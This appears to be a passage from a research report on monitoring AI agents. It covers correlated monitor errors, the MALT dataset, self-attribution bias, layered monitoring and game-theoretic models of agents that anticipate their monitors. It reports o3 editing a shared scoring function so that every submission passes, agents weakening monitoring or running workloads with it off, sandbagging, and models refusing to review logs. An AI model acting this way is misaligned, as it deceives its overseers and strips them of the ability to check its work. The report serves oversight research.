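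Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helped little. With one kind of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing a second monitor should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its model family. However, the experiment used short factual claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

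They also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is bigger than another and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. A company could ask its monitors, in separate sessions, whether the user authorised a payment and whether the agent made it without authorisation. This check misses the error if both monitors get both answers wrong, because their answers are then consistent.

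Large panels of models suffer from the same problem. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

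The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If a company upgrades both its agents and its monitors, each could make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes could be common to both.

### Testing AI reviewers on labelled transcripts

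To measure a monitor's errors, researchers need runs that people have already labelled. METR (2025) built a dataset of such runs, MALT, from 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. It includes examples of reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80–90% of bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate.

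A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of METR's original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for users outside the laboratory.

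All the reviewers caught one flagrant case, in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem in Rust. o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now count every submission as correct.

Sandbagging often leaves no such trace. A deliberate mistake can result in the same code as an honest one, so the agent's reasoning may be the only evidence of intent. METR found that access to the reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking.

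Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they stayed close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A company should check a new monitor for refusals before deploying it, and treat any refusal as an alarm, because otherwise the runs that the monitor refuses to read will pass as harmless.

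### Counting cases and catching them

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

An estimate doesn't require the monitor to be right about each run, because the company can correct the total for the known error rates:

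base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 23% of runs, the estimated base rate is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 20%. A developer could use this to check whether a new version of a model cheats more than the last one, without knowing which runs contain cheating.

The correction works much less well for rare misbehaviour. When one run in 10,000 is bad, this monitor flags 5.009% of all runs, and almost all of those are false alarms. If the company believes the false-positive rate is 4.9% when it is 5%, it will estimate that 0.12% of runs are bad, twelve times the true rate. The error rates can also change when the agents get new tasks. AI reviewers are therefore useful for estimating how common something like reward hacking is in training, but not for estimating the rate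 of sabotage that may occur a few times a year.

### Biases of AI reviewers

METR had to rely on AI reviewers to investigate the Hugging Face incident because the agents involved had left more than a thousand very long transcripts. The analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage, according to Hall and Thompson. In its August report, METR (2026) described the reviewing agents as "often-unreliable" and warned that its own impressions probably reflected their biases.

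One bias was that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. METR didn't establish the cause, but one possible cause is that a long transcript contains much of the agent's own justification for its actions. A reviewer that accepts this justification will tend to miss runs in which the agent has convinced itself that an improper action is justified. Here too, it may help to have the reviewer judge the actions before considering the agent's explanation.

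A related bias appears when a model judges its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same action both when it appeared in a new conversation as material from a user and when it appeared as something the model had just done. Across ten models, ratings were generally more favourable in the second case, though not for every combination of model and task.

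The bias was stronger for bad work than for good, so it made the ratings less informative. When models rated the correctness of code in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when they rated their own code in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when they wrote and rated the code in a single response. In an email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure was its own previous action. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably reduce the bias.

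Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and weak or absent when the researchers inserted someone else's action into the conversation. An ordinary test on a fixed set of examples can therefore make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is. A company can avoid most of the problem by giving each action to the monitor in a new conversation, even if the monitor and the agent are the same model.

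This doesn't answer whether a model is more lenient towards other models from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol was reviewing agents from its own developer, OpenAI, but METR's observation alone can't show that a reviewer from another company would have done better. There is better evidence that models from the same developer share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were substantially more correlated than those of models from different developers. A reviewer that misses the same problems as the agent will pass some bad runs even if it doesn't favour the agent. Hall and Thompson have begun to study favouritism separately.

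### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's internal system, which the company described in October 2026, has four automated layers before people respond, compared with two stages in the example. Such a chain reserves resource-intensive work for the runs that need it. A developer can apply the first layer's probes widely, while an agent that searches through files and logs might take minutes or hours on a single case.

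People may have few alarms to handle. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier monitor, built on GPT-5.4, covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, so the false-positive rate at that level can't have been much above 0.01%. METR and Hall and Thompson measured detection at a false-positive rate 500 times higher, so we can't use their detection rates to estimate how much this monitor caught. We also can't infer how many bad runs it missed from the small number of alerts.

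The October findings included failures after detection as well as gaps in coverage. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two cases in which agents weakened monitoring. Neither was rated severe enough to alert the security team immediately. Zorz also notes that agents had launched workloads with monitoring turned off. A severity rating is in effect another threshold, so a case that the monitor has found may still wait if its rating is too low.

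Coverage can matter as much as accuracy. OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents can automatically stop some kinds of request, covers others without being able to stop them, and excludes one older interface. If a fifth of a company's bad runs went through an unmonitored interface, a monitor that caught 95% of the rest would catch 76% of all bad runs. OpenAI also states in its documentation that a flag means an agent's actions need review, not that the agent did anything wrong. This is sensible when most alarms may be false.

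OpenAI evaluates its internal system with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and *red-teaming*, in which people try to get past the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only cases that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can cover behaviour that has never happened, though they may be easier to detect than real ones.

Auditing a random sample of unflagged runs can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, though only if they are fairly common. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 of the 95,000 runs that the first monitor in the example passes each day, and find nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, when *n* random cases contain no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. The company can conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged runs are bad, but this still allows for 285 missed cases a day. The monitor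 actually misses one every two days, so auditors sampling at this rate would take about six months, on average, to find one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places monitoring alongside sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. The sandboxes and safeguards limit the harm from each missed run, so they affect where a company should set the alarm threshold. If the sandbox is weak, a missed run can do more damage, so the company should set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

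### Checking a reported accuracy

A claim that a monitor catches 90% of bad runs is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers measured that figure. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong with the measurement, and all four can be answered from METR's documentation for MALT.

**How did the researchers get the bad runs?** MALT contains 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR found them partly by looking for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", so it may have missed subtler cases. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model delete mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. It edited every run's reasoning the same way so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which runs were bad. METR acknowledges that these examples are often obvious, and an agent that sandbagged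 for its own reasons might hide it better.

Wrong labels can make a monitor look less accurate than it is. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs. METR presumed that the other 8,229 were harmless, but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs, so it would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on the unreviewed runs. METR therefore reported its monitors' accuracy only on the reviewed runs.

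**What was the base rate?** Of the reviewed runs in MALT, 1,676 (62%) contain a behaviour that METR was looking for. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of 96%. In the company with ten bad runs a day, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.16%. METR selected many of the runs for looking unusual, so it warns that the frequencies in MALT don't show how common the behaviour is.

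A monitor's false-positive rate depends on its alarm threshold, and the test must include enough harmless runs to measure that rate at the threshold the company needs. MALT has 1,014 reviewed harmless runs, enough to measure a 5% false-positive rate fairly well. But even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a true rate of up to 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms a day in the example. A company that can handle only 50 a day needs a rate of 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor achieves this, the company would have to test it on about 6,000 harmless runs and get no false alarms.

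## When the agent models its monitor

The error rates from any test, even one on 6,000 harmless runs, hold only while agents behave as they did in the test. An agent that can predict how a monitor will interpret its actions may choose different ones. Most of the methods described so far assume the agent doesn't do this.

### Actions as signals

The invoice monitor counts a check on an invoice from supplier X as evidence against bias, because its table says that a biased agent checks only 30% of X's invoices. Suppose that figure comes from agents that didn't know about the monitor. When a new agent checks its first three invoices from X, the monitor lowers its estimate of the probability that the agent is biased from 2% to about 0.1%. But a biased agent that expects close scrutiny of its early work might check those invoices as often as a careful one would. The three checks would then be equally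 likely from both types, and the probability of bias should have stayed at about 2%, almost 20 times the monitor's estimate.

The checks have become *signals*, actions an agent chooses partly to influence what an observer concludes. To interpret a signal, the monitor needs the probability of the action given both the agent's type and its beliefs about the monitor. Observing thirty checks under the same scrutiny would make the monitor more confident, but it wouldn't learn how the agent behaves without scrutiny.

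Honest agents can change their behaviour too. An agent that learns it will be stopped for making unchecked payments may start referring every doubtful invoice to a person. Its behaviour then departs from the baseline even though it has nothing to hide.

A biased agent gains nothing from its bias if it imitates a careful agent on every invoice. To benefit, it has to behave differently on at least one invoice, and a monitor could detect that difference.

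### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. The first wins if both coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. The first player is like a monitor trying to predict an agent, and the second is like an agent trying to make the prediction fail.

Suppose the predictor keeps a tally and always predicts the side that the other player has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. A player who knows this rule can keep the same tally and show the opposite side. The first prediction is heads, so the player shows tails. Tails is now ahead, so the next prediction is tails and the player shows heads. The predictor loses every round, although the two counts never differ by more than one and the tally looks like that of a fair coin. A more sophisticated rule does no better if it always gives a definite prediction and the other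 player can work out its predictions in advance.

A predictor that tosses its coin instead of predicting the other player's choice wins half the rounds on average, whatever the other player does. If the other player shows heads with probability *p*, the coins match with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. Random inspections use the same idea.

Matching pennies is a worst case for monitoring because the players' interests are completely opposed and the second player knows the first one's rule. Most deployed agents probably don't aim to make a monitor's predictions fail, and a company can keep some details of its monitor private. But an agent may be able to guess a good deal about a monitor built on the same language model as the agent.

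### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

A predictor that keeps losing might notice that the other player is anticipating its tally and start predicting the opposite of what the tally suggests. The other player might anticipate this too. *Recursive reasoning* means modelling an agent that is modelling you, to some finite depth.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) turns this idea into a planning method. It builds on the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-term result.

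Their example is a game with two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, which loses the player 100 points. The player can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 85%. Opening the right-hand door would then yield 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the player should listen again. After a second growl from the left, the probability rises to 97%, and opening the right-hand door would yield about 6.7 points on average.

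Now a second player joins the game. Whenever either player opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again. If the second player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the probability is back to 85%. An ordinary POMDP can represent the second player only as noise, for example by modelling each door as opening 10% of the time. But the second player chooses based on the growls they have heard, and perhaps on what they think the first player will do.

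Each state in an *interactive POMDP* therefore combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs. After every step, the planner has to work out what the other agent probably did, what it probably observed, and how this changed its beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build these models from the bottom up. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 agents, at level 2 about level-1 agents, and so on. The models at each level can also include agents that follow a simple rule and have no beliefs. Papers number the levels slightly differently. The following table applies the idea to invoices from supplier X, with level 0 as a monitor that thinks the agent follows a fixed rule:

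| Level | Assumption about the other side | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at level 0 | The agent acts the same whether or not anyone is watching | Counts every check as evidence against bias |
| Agent at level 1 | The monitor is at level 0 | If biased, behaves better when it expects scrutiny |
| Monitor at level 2 | The agent may be at level 1 | Gives less weight to checks that the agent made under scrutiny |
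| Agent at level 3 | The monitor may be at level 2 | Allows for this change in weight |

Each level multiplies the work. If the planner considers up to *M* models at every level, solving a problem at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3, and even one can be very hard to solve. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons for the difficulty: the planner has to consider a huge number of combined states, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks, and the nesting makes both problems worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the first problem by sampling beliefs at each level, but the sampling doesn't reduce the number of plans.

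### Why a shallow model can't represent a deeper agent

A level-2 monitor models only agents at lower levels. A level-3 agent acts on its model of the level-2 monitor, so the monitor would need a model of itself, including the part that predicts the agent, to represent that agent correctly. The monitor can avoid this problem by moving to level 4, but only until the agent moves to level 5.

Dropping the limit on depth doesn't help, because if each program predicts the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) also points out that no procedure can always determine a program's output, since someone could write a program that uses the procedure to find its own output and then returns the opposite. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also come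 from self-reference.

A monitor that reasons less deeply than the agent has trouble representing how the agent reasons, but it might still predict the agent's actions from a simple pattern, or notice that the actions fit none of its models.

A developer also has powers that the players in these models lack. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can see or directly change another's model. A developer can read an agent's activations, retrain it, or rerun a saved copy that doesn't remember the previous run. The assumption can also fail in the agent's favour, because text the agent writes might sway the judgement of a language-model monitor that reads it.

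Deeper reasoning about other agents isn't always better. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but hurt in simpler ones. Such reasoning takes computation, and stopping at the wrong level can lead to a false conclusion. A monitor that assumes every agent is at level 1 would discount all good behaviour under scrutiny, so an honest agent could do little to show that it is honest.

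### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem seems to offer a way around the problem of levels. It doesn't require either player to reason to any particular depth, but it needs five premises:

- The same game repeats forever, and every player sees every action.
- Each player knows its own rewards, though not necessarily the others'.
- Each has beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule.
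- Each always acts in the way that is best according to its beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs give some probability to everything that can really happen.

If all five hold, the players' predictions become accurate, and they end up playing almost as they would in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*. This is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching, even if it knew what the others were doing.

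The last premise is hard to meet when the agent models its monitor. A player meets it if its prior gives positive weight to the others' true strategies, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth". When an agent follows a fixed rule, a monitor can meet the premise by including that rule on its list. But an agent that models its monitor chooses its strategy partly in response to the monitor's beliefs. Suppose the company adds a type called "biased agent that avoids this monitor's alarms". Adding it changes when the alarm goes off, which changes what such an agent would do, so the new type is immediately out of date.

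The players therefore need a list that contains the best response to beliefs about that same list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One strategy never defects first. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies does best by cooperating until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defecting. That strategy is already on the list. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list and the guarantee no longer holds.

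### Two impossibility results

The example raises the question of whether a larger list could work. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that there are severe limits. His result covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does better by responding to the opponent's action than by revealing its own first. Matching pennies is one of them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the theorem as four conditions that no set of strategies can meet all at once:

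- *Learnability:* each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry:* the set also contains simple variants of each strategy, such as the same one with heads and tails swapped.
- *Purity:* for every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- *Consistency:* each player can find a nearly optimal response in the set.

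Matching pennies between two deterministic players shows why the conditions conflict. A player that learned to predict the other would win nearly every round. Only one player can win each round, so they can't both learn to predict each other.

Even with a broad list of types, a monitor's designer therefore can't count on both sides predicting each other while responding nearly optimally. But Nachbar's theorem doesn't mean the agent will win. An agent that doesn't try to avoid prediction, or is bad at it, may be as easy to learn as any other. The theorem also doesn't cover games in which one action is always at least as good as the rest, so a company may be able to avoid the conflict by making honest behaviour the agent's best choice whatever the monitor does.

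Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a related result in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each player's rewards. A player who maximises its expected reward has a reason to randomise only if two actions are equally good. Suppose the first player in matching pennies gets 1 point for a match and an extra 0.001 for playing heads. Heads and tails are then equally good only if the player believes the opponent will play heads with probability exactly 0.4995. If the size of the extra reward is random, the player's belief has essentially no chance of equalling the required value. The players therefore don't randomise, but they can't both be predictable either, because each would exploit the other. So either they fail to learn to predict each other, or they don't act rationally on their beliefs.

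For monitoring, the result gives us reason not to expect two optimising systems to settle into the right amount of randomness by themselves. People can still build randomness in. A company can program a monitor to inspect one run in twenty at random, whether or not the monitor would otherwise be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

### A set that contains its own predictors

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that does contain best responses to itself. It includes every strategy that an ordinary computer program can follow, with or without randomness. The construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that a program can query about whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some number. The other program may be querying the same oracle.

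The oracle avoids the paradox of the contrary program by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle to find out which of two outputs it is more likely to give, then gives the output the oracle didn't name. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program gives each output half the time. The outputs are then equally likely, so neither answer is wrong.

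Wyeth and colleagues explain how this set avoids both impossibility results. It violates Nachbar's purity condition because some of its strategies randomise in a way no deterministic strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's argument requires rewards that can vary by any real number, which this set doesn't allow. The oracle can also fill in the behaviour of programs that would otherwise never finish, which gives it enough freedom to make two actions exactly equal in value.

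The 2016 paper proves that agents who don't know the game at first can still reach an ε-Nash equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*. Each agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The randomness makes the agents explore, whereas a purely Bayesian agent may avoid an action forever because it wrongly believes the action would do lasting damage. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players are purely Bayesian and know the game, so they supply the missing proof.

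The result shows that mutual prediction is logically possible, but it doesn't show how to build a monitor. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Some programs can approximate one ever more closely, but their output never indicates how close they are. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. Two copies of one language model have a lot in common, but nothing ensures that their guesses about each other will agree.

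Even a monitor that learns the correct probabilities of an agent's actions may predict those actions poorly. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the present round learn that each side comes up half the time, but they still guess wrong in half the rounds. An equilibrium is not necessarily safe either, because the agent may still misbehave from time to time.

### A defence for the shallower player

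In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) assume that the opponent reasons more deeply than the player. Their defence checks whether the opponent's behaviour and the player's own results fit any type the player knows, without trying to understand the opponent. If none fits, the player switches to a cautious policy.

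The first test is an ultimatum game repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two want to keep at least 10% and 50% of the money, respectively. The receiver can push the last two into better offers by refusing low ones. Refusing doesn't change a random sender's offers, so the receiver does best to accept anything from that type.

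A deeper sender can predict these inferences. It opens with a generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then offers much less. The low offers don't change the receiver's mind, since a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. On average, deceptive senders that wanted at least 10% of the money kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and those that wanted at least half kept 70% more.

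The defence adds two checks after each round:

1. *Behaviour.* The receiver compares the offers with what each known type would typically do. For a type whose choices don't depend on the past, it compares the frequency of each action with the expected frequency. For other types, it simulates many sequences of offers and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a real sequence that shrinks unusually much or little is suspicious.
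2. *Reward.* The receiver simulates how much it would have earned in total against each type. Its actual earnings have to fall within the normal range.

The receiver rules out any type that fails either check for the rest of the game. If no type is left, it uses a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every later offer, so both players earn nothing more. The threat works because the deceiver can predict it. Alon and colleagues found that the deceptive sender still pretended to be random but had to vary its offers and give away more. With the settings they highlight, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

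The settings were difficult to choose, and none of the 25 combinations tested was best against all three senders. Strict settings often flagged a sender that really was random, and the receiver then lost money by refusing its offers. Against the deceiver that wanted at least 10%, some settings reduced the receiver's reward only slightly, but others more than halved it compared with having no defence. The deceiver that wanted at least half would play only when the settings were lenient.

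The second game is *zero-sum*, so one player's gain is the other's loss. At the start, chance selects one of two tables of payoffs. For 12 rounds, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, but they learn their rewards only at the end. These are the row player's payoffs:

| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
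| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Only the row player may know which table is in use. A simple row player who knows it is the first plays the top row, which has the higher average. The column player notices this and picks the middle column, so neither side gains. A deceptive row player instead opens as if the second table were in use. The column player then picks the left column and loses 4 points a round. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points. A column player who reasons more deeply recognises the bluff, picks the right column and takes 2 points a round from the deceiver.

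In this last pairing, Alon and colleagues gave the defence to the row player, the deceiver, which now needed protection itself. The column player's choices matched none of the types the row player knew, which triggered the behaviour check. The reward check couldn't help because the rewards were hidden. The row player switched to the row with the best worst-case outcome, which is the top row in the first table and the one an honest player would choose. The column player's best response was the middle column, and both players earned 0.

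The researchers acknowledge that a deeper agent can also model the defence. If it models the weaker player accurately, it can predict exactly when the checks will raise an alarm and adjust its behaviour. They argue that this limits its gains, because its actions must look typical and its victim must earn about as much as expected. They also warn that the checks can mistake an ordinary modelling error for deception.

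A company could use the reward check by comparing what it has paid each supplier with the value of what that supplier provided. This would limit the total loss from a long series of small overpayments. It would do little against a single action that causes all the damage at once, because the loss would appear in the totals only afterwards. Both games also had only a few known types and clear rewards, so we can't tell from the 40% figure how well such checks would work on language-model agents.

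### Whether current models recognise tests

Today's models can treat a monitored situation differently without solving an interactive POMDP. They may only need to notice that the situation looks like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is an agent's recognition that it is being tested. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise far more often when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task, which should worry anyone designing a monitor.

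Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews their findings. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These rates are lower limits on evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

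Another method, used by Li and colleagues, is to show a model the transcript of a conversation or an agent's run and ask it up to five questions about whether the transcript comes from a test or from real use. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Their collection has 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. For the 12 models they examined, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, and the newest model in each company's family did best. More capable models have appeared since, so current results may well be higher. In an earlier study that Li and colleagues cite, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall but 0.95 for agents' runs, which are the transcripts that matter most for monitoring.

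The measurement depends on which questions are asked and which system wrote the transcript. Questions that suited one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so the researchers choose the questions separately for each model. Every model they tested judged real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini. A researcher who ignored this could mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in awareness. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, and it measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers this without being asked.

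Activation probes use a model's internal activations, so they don't depend on what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction from prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open models they studied, this direction separated real users' prompts from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which outputs would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19.

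The probe may succeed partly by detecting text that reads like an exam, because its test questions came from a benchmark for honesty and the other prompts from ordinary chats. But when the researchers pushed the activations of some of these models towards the test side, the models mentioned being tested more often, so the direction has some influence on what a model writes. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which changing such directions altered behaviour relevant to safety.

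### What awareness does to test results

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is judging it, or worse because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose in a test of ability. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

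Tests provide less evidence when the agent recognises them. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a developer who runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour can put the true rate below about 0.3%. But if the agent recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 100 tests show how it behaves otherwise, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises every test, the developer learns nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. The developer rarely knows precisely what share of tests the agent recognises, and estimates based on reading its reasoning will tend to be too low.

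Tests that look more like real use should be less distorted by agents recognizing that they are being tested. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that uses recent data from real use to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. Outside evaluators usually can't see such data because it is private, so OpenAI examined whether a public collection of conversations could replace it.

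Reusing real conversations doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation with text from the model under study, but the original writer's style still affected the scores no matter how many they replaced.

Even a perfectly realistic test can predict only how an agent behaves in deployment while the agent thinks someone may be watching, not what it would do if it became certain that nobody was.

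## Limiting the harm when the monitor is misled

If an agent behaves well only while it thinks someone may be watching, a monitor can observe it for months and still be badly wrong about it. The company therefore has to decide how much to rely on the monitor's model. Designers of poker programs face a similar decision, and researchers have measured the losses that result from different choices.

### The trade-off in poker

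Matching pennies shows the trade-off in its simplest form. Suppose the predictor has a model in which the other player shows heads 70% of the time:

| How often the predictor says heads | Rounds won if the model is right | Rounds won against a player who knows the predictor's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much worse it can do than the safest strategy when the opponent knows it and responds as well as possible. Saying heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 10 percentage points and gains 4 points if the model is right.

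In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured the same trade-off in two-player Texas Hold'em. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a nearly best response to each model. These responses won a lot against the programs they were designed to beat and usually lost to the others.

The researchers' remedy, the *restricted Nash response*, is a strategy for playing an opponent who follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as possible against that strategy. To compute it, they start each hand with a hidden coin toss that decides whether the opponent has to follow the model, then solve this new game for an equilibrium. The result is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1. They prove that for any *p* above 0, no strategy that is equally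 or less exploitable does better against the model.

This table shows average winnings per hand for three of the seven programs, in thousandths of a small bet. Folding every hand loses 750.

| Program modelled | Best response, against that program | Best response, against seven others | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, against seven others | Equilibrium play, against that program |
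|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |

Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the restricted responses had an exploitability of about 100, measured in a simplified version of the game. These responses gave up much of the possible winnings against weak programs but still won several times as much as equilibrium play.

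Restricted responses also lost less when the opponent changed slightly. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm. Against one of them, the best response to that program won 106, while the best response to the other won only 75. The corresponding restricted responses won 111 and 105. A company that replaces its agent with a slightly newer version is in a similar position, since its old model of the agent may be nearly right.

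### An opponent that sets a trap

An opponent can also deliberately make the model wrong. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that a player may play one way at first, wait for the modeller to adapt, and then exploit the adaptation.

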